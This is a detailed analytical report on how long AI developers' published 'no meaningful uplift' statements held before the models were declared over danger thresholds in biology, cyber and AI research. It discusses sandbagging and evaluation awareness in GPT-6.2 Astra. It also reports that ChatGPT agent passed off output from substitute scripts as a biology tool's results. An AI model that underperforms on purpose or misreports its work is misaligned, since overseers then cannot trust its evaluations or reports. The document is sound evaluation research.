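# How long "no meaningful uplift" statements about AI models lasted before a threshold was crossed

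## What is being measured: exclusion statements, thresholds and the time between them

Companies that build the most capable AI models, and several government institutes, test the models for abilities that could help someone do severe harm, and publish their conclusions. Most of this testing concerns biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research. At first, the testers mostly concluded that a model could not help much. Since 2025, developers have declared, for one danger level after another, that a newer model could help, or that they could no longer rule this out. The number of days between the two kinds of statement can be counted, although no standard dataset of these intervals seems to exist.

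For example, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, reported from a trial with 100 people that the company's GPT-4 model gave "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of plans for making a biological threat. Uplift is the extra success a person has at a harmful task with an AI model, compared with using other resources such as the internet. On 17 July 2025, 533 days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and chose to treat it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the lower of the two danger levels in its safety policy. OpenAI cited that choice when it put GPT-5 at the same level in that model's system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests.

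Both ends of the 533-day interval are uncertain. OpenAI's 2024 summary said the uplift was too small to be conclusive, so the first statement means only that a small trial found little uplift. The interval ends with OpenAI's decision to apply safeguards while it was still unsure whether a newer model had crossed the threshold. The second statement does not refute the first, because the two are about different models, and GPT-4 may well still give no more than a mild uplift. In July 2025, OpenAI could no longer say this about its newest model, so it lost one argument that the model was safe to release.

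### The inability argument and why it expires

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Several British industries already use them, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to AI, distinguishing four families of argument. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. A control argument is that the model might be able to cause one, but monitoring and other restraints would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would behave well even though it could do harm. A deference argument rests on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible.

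The inability argument has six parts. A red team (people whose job is to think like attackers) lists the ways in which users or the model itself could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real thing. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training on those tasks. The developer also argues that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model will keep failing throughout the "deployment window" (the period when it will be in use), and that the red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the people it is imitating.

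Most of this describes a model on the day of the test. The claim about the deployment window is a forecast, and it is the part of the argument that can become outdated. The model may learn in use, someone may train it further, or outsiders may write better scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, call tools or check its own work. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers guard against this with a margin of safety, by showing that the model also fails much easier versions of the dangerous task, so that a modest improvement after release would not matter. If the margin is narrow, the argument can still hold formally a few months later but provide very little assurance.

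A developer can show that a model has a dangerous ability by demonstrating it, but to rule the ability out, the developer has to show that it looked hard enough. Careful prompting alone can sometimes raise a model's score a great deal, and more advanced models might deliberately underperform. A mistaken exclusion is therefore easier to make than a mistaken demonstration, so an interval counted from published statements can overstate how long the ability was missing.

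Clymer and colleagues rated this kind of argument strong for the confidence it can give but weak for "scalability", meaning how well it extends to more capable systems. They reasoned that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities, such as earning enough online to keep copies of itself running. They expected developers to argue from inability first, then from control, then from trustworthiness.

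*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) later applied the idea to offensive cyber capabilities. It was written by a group from the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Its top claim is that a model lacks the offensive cyber capabilities that would pose unacceptable risk. The template breaks this claim into risk models, each describing how an attacker might use the system. It then derives proxy tasks from each risk model, specifies the test conditions for each task, and uses the test results as the base of the argument. This structure improves on an ordinary system card because a critic can point to the step that fails. But the results apply to only one model and one round of tests, so the argument has to be rebuilt for each new release.

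The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that defines its danger levels, stated that the models' "own limitations" had until then given the company confidence that they were safe to deploy. It added that systems able to create meaningful risk would arrive soon, and in biology they arrived 93 days later.

The same policy shows why it matters how long an inability argument holds. A model at the High level needs robust safeguards before release. A model at the upper level, Critical, needs them while it is still in development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards are. A company therefore has only as long as the inability argument holds to build whatever will replace it. If the company expects two years and gets three months, it must release the model without adequate protection, stop, or change its rules.

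The argument that a model is below a threshold sometimes weakens before it fails. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, stated in the public log of changes to its safety policy on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. It also said that ruling the threshold out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

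### The thresholds

A statement that a model is below a threshold means little unless the reader knows what the threshold is. The table describes three developers' thresholds in plain words. OpenAI's come from its April 2025 framework. According to its post *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open unprecedented routes. Anthropic's thresholds come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's come from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

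| Domain | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of an agent with no person involved | Known weapons (CB-1): significantly helps people with, say, a science degree to make or obtain and use a weapon of catastrophic potential. Novel weapons (CB-2): stands in for the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
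| Cyberattack | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and runs new kinds of attack from a general goal | No threshold in the policy's table | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Worth a strong mid-career research engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | Substantially speeds up AI progress over its historical rate, or can fully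 automate the work of any Google team that improves AI |

Anthropic uses the labels CB-1 and CB-2 in its assessments of individual models. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of them, describes CB-1 in the same words that the policy uses for its known-weapons threshold.

Cells in the same row measure uplift against different baselines. In biology, OpenAI counts help beyond what a person could get from the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses as its baseline a team with access to nothing better than the best AI models of 2023. The January 2024 trial compared GPT-4 with the internet at that time. A model could cross a threshold based on 2021 tools and still add little to what a rival product already offers for free, and the phrase "no meaningful uplift" can leave it unclear which comparison its author meant.

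The mismatch is greater in AI research. OpenAI's High level describes how useful a model is to a research staff. Anthropic's second condition describes the speed of the whole field's progress, and it applies if the company observes or expects the doubling. An organisation can therefore cross that threshold without any particular model having done so. Because Anthropic's cyber cell is empty, the table has no threshold against which to judge a statement about Claude's hacking ability.

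The definitions also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, though the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 17 November, still sorts its tests under High and Critical.

### Three measures of one history

An exclusion statement is a dated, published statement that a named model does not reach a named threshold or gives no meaningful uplift. A declared crossing is a dated, published statement that a model has reached the threshold. Most developers issue several exclusion statements before a crossing, one with each release, so the interval can be measured from any of them.

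Let e₁ be the date of the first exclusion statement for a threshold, eₙ the date of the last, and c the date of the declared crossing. The first-exclusion interval, c − e₁, is the total time the developer relied on inability for this threshold. The last-exclusion gap, c − eₙ, is the time between the most recent exclusion statement and the declared crossing. Remaining life is calculated separately for each statement, and for one published on date eᵢ it is c − eᵢ. This is the relevant figure for a reader who finds an exclusion statement in a new system card and wants to know how much longer such statements will be available.

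Here is a made-up developer with five releases and one threshold.

| Day | Release | Published verdict | Remaining life of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | Below the threshold | 540 days |
| 200 | B | Below the threshold | 340 days |
| 390 | C | Below the threshold | 150 days |
| 480 | D | Below the threshold | 60 days |
| 540 | E | Threshold met | none |

The first-exclusion interval is 540 days and the last-exclusion gap is 60 days. The mean remaining life is 272.5 days and the median is 245 days. Someone could use the same accurate dates to claim that safety statements last a year and a half, by quoting the interval, or two months, by quoting the gap.

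Much of the spread between these figures comes from the number and timing of the exclusions. If a developer publishes n exclusions at equal intervals d, and the crossing comes d after the last one, then the first-exclusion interval is nd, the last-exclusion gap is d, and the mean remaining life is (n + 1)d/2. With four exclusions, the longest figure is four times the shortest, whatever the models can do. In the made-up history, it is nine times the shortest because the releases cluster towards the end.

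Each measure also depends on factors unrelated to capability. The last-exclusion gap depends largely on how often a company releases models. If the developer had released one more model on day 520, also below the threshold, the gap would fall from 60 days to 20 and the mean remaining life would fall to 222, while the first-exclusion interval would not change. The first-exclusion interval depends partly on how early the company began publishing verdicts. If the developer had started a year earlier, with a much weaker model that nobody worried about, that interval would rise to 905 days and the last-exclusion gap would stay at 60.

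Remaining life is the least arbitrary of the three measures for someone making a decision, but its average gives every statement equal weight. A company that releases a model each month therefore adds many short values just before a crossing, which pull the average down. Listing the individual values is more informative than reporting a single mean.

### Coding rules

Turning real documents into dates takes judgement, and the judgement has to be the same each time.

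A statement opens an interval only if it is dated, names a model, and says either that the model is below a named threshold or that it gives no meaningful uplift in one of the three domains. For example, OpenAI states in the system card for GPT-5.6, a family of models named Sol, Terra and Luna, that none of them reach High in AI self-improvement. In the same card, OpenAI treats all three as High in cybersecurity and biology, and says they don't reach Critical in cybersecurity. One document can therefore extend the interval for one threshold and come after the interval for another has ended, so each threshold needs its own record.

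A hedged statement can still count as an exclusion. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold, so that statement counts, and the record includes the difficulty Anthropic acknowledged alongside the date. General remarks about a company's models do not count, so the sentence in OpenAI's April 2025 framework does not qualify, though it is relevant. Silence does not count either, nor does a claim that safeguards make a model safe, because that claim is about control rather than the model's capability.

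OpenAI's January 2024 finding barely meets these rules. OpenAI named a model and reported at most a mild uplift, but it named no threshold and called the result inconclusive. Any interval measured from that finding, including the 533 days, needs to be shown beside a second interval measured from the first exclusion statement that mentions the High level.

An exclusion statement can end in three ways, each with its own date. The weakest is a statement that the developer cannot rule the capability out. A precautionary classification is stronger, because the developer treats the model as over the threshold and applies the corresponding safeguards, though without evidence that the model is over it. ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 were both classified this way in biology. The strongest is a positive finding, in which the developer concludes that the model meets the threshold.

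OpenAI went from the weakest kind of statement to the strongest within a month over Astra, a model it was preparing for release in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that Astra met it. It explained that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

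The choice of ending hardly matters for Astra, since the whole sequence took 25 days, but it matters a great deal in biology. OpenAI's wording there stayed at "treating as High" through GPT-5.6. By GPT-6.2 the wording was firmer. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a determination that both models in that release "meet" the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. If only a positive finding can close an interval, the count that began in January 2024 could run to as much as 1,021 days instead of 533, depending on which card first used "meet". Each interval therefore has to be labelled with the kind of ending it uses, and intervals with different endings should not be averaged together.

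This report measures intervals between publication dates, because outsiders can check them. The tests happen earlier, and developers seldom say when. If the delay between test and publication differs at the two ends of an interval, the interval is off by that difference. The delay for Astra was only a few days, since OpenAI wrote on 7 August that it had run the evaluations over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before.

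The delay between a model reaching a capability and its developer declaring the threshold met can be much longer. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review found it "plausible" that the company's models of 15 July 2026 had already crossed METR's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic declared its own automated-research threshold met on 10 November. If METR is right, and if the two thresholds are equivalent, the declaration came at least 118 days after the capability. METR claims only plausibility, so its finding doesn't justify changing the crossing date, but it fairly indicates how long after the event a declaration can come.

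That declaration is also the hardest case for the rules. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had determined the threshold to be met. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. One day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner sees no contradiction, since one document is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The wording of the threshold supports him, because a doubling that Anthropic only expects can meet it. The last-exclusion gap for the company as a whole is then one day, which is almost no evidence about capability. For a named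 model there is no crossing yet, so that interval is still running. The record should include both entries under separate headings.

An interval that is still running is right-censored, meaning that only its minimum length is known. It should be recorded as "more than X days, as of [date]", using the date of the latest document that could have ended the interval but did not. The interval for OpenAI's Critical level in biology is still running, since the GPT-6.2 verdict of 17 November 2026 placed both models at High, below Critical. Leaving such cases out would make exclusions look shorter-lived than they are, because longer intervals are more likely to be still running. Treating them as if they had ended on the day of the count would also understate how long exclusions last, though by less.

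Censoring affects the measures differently. On day 500 of the made-up history, before release E, an observer could record that the first-exclusion interval was more than 500 days and that the four remaining lives were more than 500, 300, 110 and 20 days. The observer could not record even a minimum for the last-exclusion gap, because nobody could yet know that release D's verdict would be the last of its kind.

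## Developers' documents on biological and chemical weapons

In May and July 2025, eight weeks apart, Anthropic and OpenAI each decided that they could no longer rule out the possibility that their models could meaningfully help someone make known biological or chemical weapons. Such help is the lower of each company's two thresholds. Neither company had firm evidence that its model could provide it. Both still say that their models fall short of the upper threshold, and much of the evidence for that claim is now the judgement of experts who have worked with the models.

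### OpenAI

The table gives OpenAI's main verdicts in this domain. The first comes from the January 2024 trial, and the rest come from the named models' system cards. Low and Medium are grades from the first version of the Preparedness Framework, which had four levels. OpenAI cut the scale to High and Critical in April 2025, so a grade of Low or Medium counts as ruling out High, though under an older definition. The last column gives the number of days from each verdict to 17 July 2025.

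| Published | Model | Verdict on biology and chemistry | Remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2024 | GPT-4 | "At most a mild uplift"; no threshold named | 533 days |
| 8 August 2024 | GPT-4o | Low | 343 days |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | Medium | 224 days |
| 25 February 2025 | deep research | Medium, but close to High | 142 days |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | Below High | 92 days |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High, as a precaution | interval ends |
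| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (its "thinking" model) | Treated as High, as a precaution | |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | "Treating" all three as High | |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, new versions | "Treating" both as High | |
| 30 October 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-6 | Classed as High, one level below Critical | |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Both "meet" High | |

The first-exclusion interval is 343 days if the count starts with GPT-4o, the first model here that OpenAI graded on a scale that included High, and 533 days if it starts with the January 2024 trial. The last-exclusion interval, from o3 to ChatGPT agent, is 92 days. A careful reader would not have expected a much longer one, because OpenAI had already warned in the deep research card that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known threats.

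OpenAI ended the exclusion in July because small changes had accumulated. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It based this decision on an incremental improvement over earlier models that were "already on the cusp of High capability classification". OpenAI argued that several recent steps, each of which might look minor, could together carry a model over the threshold. It also used biology tests to decide the matter for chemistry, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

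The test results fit that account. For several of these tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was trained not to refuse dangerous questions, so that refusals would not hide what it could answer.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on each stage of making a biological threat | Above 20% in every stage | o3 with web browsing was also above 20% in every stage |
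| 350 held-out virology troubleshooting questions | No higher than earlier models | The average human score is 40%, which even GPT-4o exceeded |
| 108 open-ended questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Highest of the models tested | Below the 42% of the median PhD scientist and the 54% of the scientists' consensus |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | Between 63% and 80% | 63% is the 80th-percentile PhD expert and 80% the experts' consensus |
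| Ten very hard biology questions that depend on literature search | 4 correct | o3 averages 1.5 |

The agent is far ahead of o3 only in the last row, which tests searching. SecureBio, an organisation that measures the biological risks of AI models, chose those ten questions because o3 usually failed them and because they required a wide search of published papers. The agent failed, just as o3 had, on 15 hard virology questions that searching could not help with much. SecureBio's eight testers rated the agent about level with o3 on tasks that did not require finding and combining many sources, and better on tasks that did. They judged that this advantage would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

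Some of the agent's results were probably too low. The product seems to have changed while SecureBio was running two of its other tests. The agent stopped working through long chains of searches and started answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's. In another task, it could not get a biological design tool to run, so it wrote substitute scripts and reported their output as the tool's. OpenAI described its evaluations in general as a lower bound on capability, since better prompting or further training could improve performance.

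Seven outside experts in biosafety and biosecurity also spent three to five hours each with the helpful-only model. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and for researchers from neighbouring fields who had laboratory experience. A less experienced user, such as an undergraduate with some biology, would still need practical skill and critical judgement, and the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI's threshold concerns people with basic training, who fall somewhere between those two groups, so a developer could have used this evidence to defend a finding that the threshold had or had not been crossed.

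OpenAI could have defended either decision in April, too. In the o3 card, it reported that o3 scored 43% on the laboratory-protocol questions, one point above the median scientist. By July it had lowered that figure, after removing more cases in which the model could have found the answers online. OpenAI therefore judged o3 "not High" when its published score was slightly above the expert median, but took precautions with ChatGPT agent when every model's score was below it. Other tests also counted, and the agent had new abilities, but OpenAI's willingness to say "not High" seems to have changed at least as much as the scores did.

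The gap depends on which standard OpenAI applied, even if the models are the same. If OpenAI had applied July's standard in April, it would have classed o3 as High. The deep research card came out 50 days before the o3 card, so the last-exclusion gap would have been at most 50 days, and the first-exclusion interval from GPT-4o would have been 251 days.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 August Updates* repeat the precautionary wording. *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), a report on the Argentine news site Infobae, also includes the positive finding on GPT-6.2. OpenAI therefore moved to a positive finding some time between August and 17 November 2026. If only a positive finding can end the interval, the interval after o3 is between 472 and 580 days, instead of 92.

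By that autumn OpenAI had test results that supported the verdict. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports on GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI supplies only to approved life-science organisations. After OpenAI adjusted for refusals, the model scored above its indicative thresholds for High on three of four evaluations. On a test of biological-risk knowledge, the adjusted score was 85.0% against a threshold of 80%. OpenAI added that the tests measure particular abilities and do not fully examine a model's capacity to cause biological harm.

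The adjustment for refusals matters a good deal. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI changed only which questions it will answer and who may use it. On the knowledge test, with refusals counted as wrong answers, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. The change in refusals alone therefore raised the score by 15 points, which is nearly the gap between a score that comfortably rules out crossing the threshold and the threshold itself. OpenAI's adjusted score avoids this problem by counting every refusal as correct, but that can overstate what a model knows.

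### Anthropic

Until 2026, Anthropic named its thresholds after the safeguards they required. It could release a model below the known-weapons threshold under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), but a model at or above that threshold needed the stricter ASL-3. Anthropic adopted the labels CB-1 and CB-2 later. In the table, remaining life is measured to 22 May 2025 and applies only to the lower threshold.

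| Published | Model | Known weapons (now CB-1) | Novel weapons (now CB-2) | Remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Below; ASL-2 | Below | 444 days |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Below; ASL-2 | Below | 87 days |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not be ruled out; ASL-3 | Ruled out | interval ends |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | | Not crossed | |
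| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | "Has CB-1 capabilities" | "Falls short" | |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | | Not reached | |

Anthropic's first-exclusion interval is 444 days and its last-exclusion gap is 87 days. The company gave advance warning, as OpenAI had done with deep research. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and the next model did.

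When Anthropic announced its decision on Claude Opus 4, it said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was over the threshold, though it had not determined that it was. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. In tests, Claude Opus 4 knew more biology in some areas and handled tools better in multi-step biosecurity tasks, but its results on weapons-specific knowledge were uneven. The decision also drew on an uplift trial that compared people working with and without the model.

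Mixed results were enough because developers had excluded earlier models, such as Claude 3 Opus, by pointing to tests the models failed. Once a model passes most of those tests, the developer can no longer use them to show inability, but has learned little about whether a real person could build a real weapon with the model's help. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the published benchmarks as quick to saturate, with uncertain implications for risk. Benchmarks, which in the review are closed questions that a computer can mark, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, and that reducing the uncertainty might take harder evaluations.

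If Anthropic had waited for proof that a model had crossed the threshold, it would have kept publishing statements that ruled this out, even though it no longer believed it could support them. The interval would have been longer without the models being any safer.

Anthropic has since gone beyond precaution, as OpenAI did, and judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model has CB-1 capabilities. (Fable and Mythos are one model with two sets of safeguards, and Anthropic offers Mythos, the more permissive version, only to vetted users.) The card came 467 days after the Opus 4 decision and 554 days after the last exclusion. Both figures are upper limits, since Anthropic may have reached the same conclusion about an earlier model.

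### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's record does not fit the same table. The company sets an alert threshold below each of its danger levels so that it gets a warning before a model reaches that level. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that reasons for longer before it answers, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026, had reached the danger level itself.

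Google's interval of roughly 14 months began with an alert, while the gaps of 92 and 87 days began with exclusions, so the other companies' warnings are a fairer comparison. OpenAI went from its deep research warning to a precautionary classification in 142 days, and Anthropic went from its Claude 3.7 Sonnet warning to the Opus 4 decision in 87. Google's interval was about three times as long as OpenAI's. The type of warning may explain part of the difference, because Google's alert followed from test results above a preset line, while the other two warnings were remarks about what the next model might do.

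### How much the two short gaps are worth

The similarity of the two gaps, 92 and 87 days, is only weak evidence that an exclusion in biology lasts about three more months once a developer starts to hesitate, partly because one extra release by either company in the spring of 2025 could have halved its gap.

The two endings are also not independent. Anthropic made its decision first, and OpenAI followed 56 days later. By then, Anthropic had shown that a company could release a model under stricter biological safeguards without evidence that the model was dangerous. The two companies also use some of the same tests. SecureBio ran a virology test on ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists the same test among its CB-1 evaluations. If that test is a poor guide to what a novice can do in a laboratory, the weakness affects both companies'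 evaluations.

The interval from first exclusion to crossing was 444 days for Anthropic and 343 days for OpenAI. The 101-day difference is mostly because Anthropic began publishing graded verdicts five months before OpenAI did. Anthropic's crossing came two months before OpenAI's.

### The thresholds that still hold

At the upper level, neither company's interval has ended. Anthropic first had to judge the novel-weapons threshold separately for Claude Opus 4, and by 9 November 2026 it had ruled out a crossing for more than 536 days. However, the threshold in May 2025 concerned help for state weapons programmes, while CB-2 concerns replacing rare specialists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the novel-weapons threshold among the parts of the company's policy that had changed since the previous risk report. The verdict on Mythos 5.1 is the first in the table that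 certainly came after this change, and counting from that verdict gives only 69 days.

Saying that a model has not crossed CB-2 is also a narrower claim than saying it provides "no meaningful uplift". In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. These statements are compatible because a model might make a well-funded team much faster without making up for its shortage of specialists, which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing a novel weapon.

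For Mythos 5.2, the main published evidence on this point is an exercise in which teams used the model to help them work on a hard scientific problem. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the system card. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and sixteen worked on one about rare earths. Graders scored the teams' reports on several measures, including feasibility.

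Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the sixteen bacteriophage participants and fourteen of the sixteen in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. If 16 hours is two working days, the model saved about 13 days.

No report produced with Mythos 5.2 or an earlier model has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 highly capable at literature review and computational analysis, but found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers only loosely relevant to the task, treated minor variations on existing work as new, and misjudged which technical details mattered. Anthropic gave these reasons for the exclusion, and they fit the wording of CB-2 well, because a team would want a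 rare specialist largely for this kind of judgement. The best report came from a team of phage experts, which is weak evidence, from one team, that human expertise still contributed to the quality of the reports.

The time savings and feasibility scores both call for caution. Graders and participants estimated the time savings, and no group worked without the model for comparison. The teams also ran into significant operational problems, which Anthropic said came from particular products and tools and did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. Better software could therefore raise the feasibility scores with no change to the model.

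thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 should not trigger CB-2. His complaint is that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have. Each new model does moderately better than the last, Anthropic decides whether the change is enough, and the next model starts from the new level. He doubts that this method would catch a real step change in advance.

Anthropic did not name in advance a result that would at least make it reconsider, such as a feasibility score of 6 from a team without specialists. Without one, nobody outside the company can use the rise from 8.4 to 15 days saved to estimate how long the exclusion will last. Anthropic could reply that no single number captures the threshold, because saving 15 days on reading papers is worth less than making one good decision about which approach will work, and a fixed cut-off on either measure could mislead. That is a fair reason to use judgement,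 but it does not explain why the company could not also name such a result.

In September Anthropic said that it held its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty", and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Those safeguards limit the harm ordinary users could do if the judgement is wrong. They offer less protection with Mythos, which biomedical organisations can apply to use, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For that group, safety depends more on Anthropic's vetting and on the judgement being right.

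OpenAI's models have officially stayed below its Critical level for longer. GPT-4o's grade of Low excluded Critical as well as High, and 831 days later, on 17 November 2026, OpenAI had not placed any model at Critical. That date was 488 days after the release of ChatGPT agent, the first model that OpenAI placed at High. Experts from Signature Science, a contractor with national security experience, had tested that model's help with designing new threats and rated none of their sessions as Critical. They found that the model could summarise the literature well but gave no significant uplift beyond existing resources in designing something new, feasible and dangerous.

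By GPT-6.2, the evidence was broader and in some ways harder to interpret. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several exploratory tests. In one, the model had to predict which hypotheses an experiment would support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it had to invent new methods in computational biology, and OpenAI graded accuracy and novelty separately. A third, by the firm Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms the model could carry out with no further guidance. OpenAI admitted that it did "not yet have an indicative threshold" for concerning uplift on this third test. The complaint about CB-2 therefore also applies to part of OpenAI's upper tier, although OpenAI does publish numbers at the High level.

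OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This is the most direct support for the exclusion. It is similar to Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5.2, since both models have extensive knowledge but do poorly at distinguishing good new ideas from bad ones.

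Outside tests of GPT-6.2 Astra gave conflicting results. thezvi notes that Sequitur Research found large improvements, while the model did slightly worse on OpenAI's own High-level tests and made small net progress on its Critical-level tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes "mixed changes" and no distinct step up in biological capability. The model scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology questions and lower on two other knowledge tests.

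Differences that small are hard to interpret. Infobae reports that on 30 October OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on one of those two tests from 61.6% to 59.2%, because SecureBio had left web search on for that model and off for the models it was compared with. That setting had changed the score by 2.4 points, nearly as much as the gain in virology from one model to the next.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, may also explain the flat scores. thezvi thinks it best fits the GPT-6.2 results, because the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating, but is not confident. The evidence for sandbagging is circumstantial, and ordinary noise would also produce scores that rise on some tests and fall on others. The usual corrections would not settle the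 question. SecureBio excludes refused questions from its scores, which accounts for open refusals, but a model that gave wrong answers on purpose would still look less able than it is.

SecureBio also found a problem with the safeguards relied on once a model is at High. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests in one hazardous benchmark, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. SecureBio received the model on 26 October, 22 days before its release, and delivered its final report four days before the release.

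OpenAI also wrote in the GPT-6.2 card, in a passage thezvi quotes, that it is "beginning to prepare" for crossing the Critical threshold in biology. It is developing four representative scenarios to guide its analysis of the threats and the safeguards it would need.

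## Developers' documents on cyberattack capability

OpenAI has declared both of its danger levels crossed in cybersecurity, which it has not done in biology. It rated GPT-4o Low in August 2024 and Astra Critical in September 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published less about cyber thresholds and word them differently. Anthropic says its newest model is below its upper threshold, although that model scores close to Astra on at least one test.

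### The High threshold, worked through

OpenAI graded GPT-4o's cyber risk as Low on 8 August 2024, a decision that needed little judgement. The company had tested the model on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text. GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school challenges, none of the university ones and 1% of the professional ones. A model could score much higher and still be of little use to a serious attacker.

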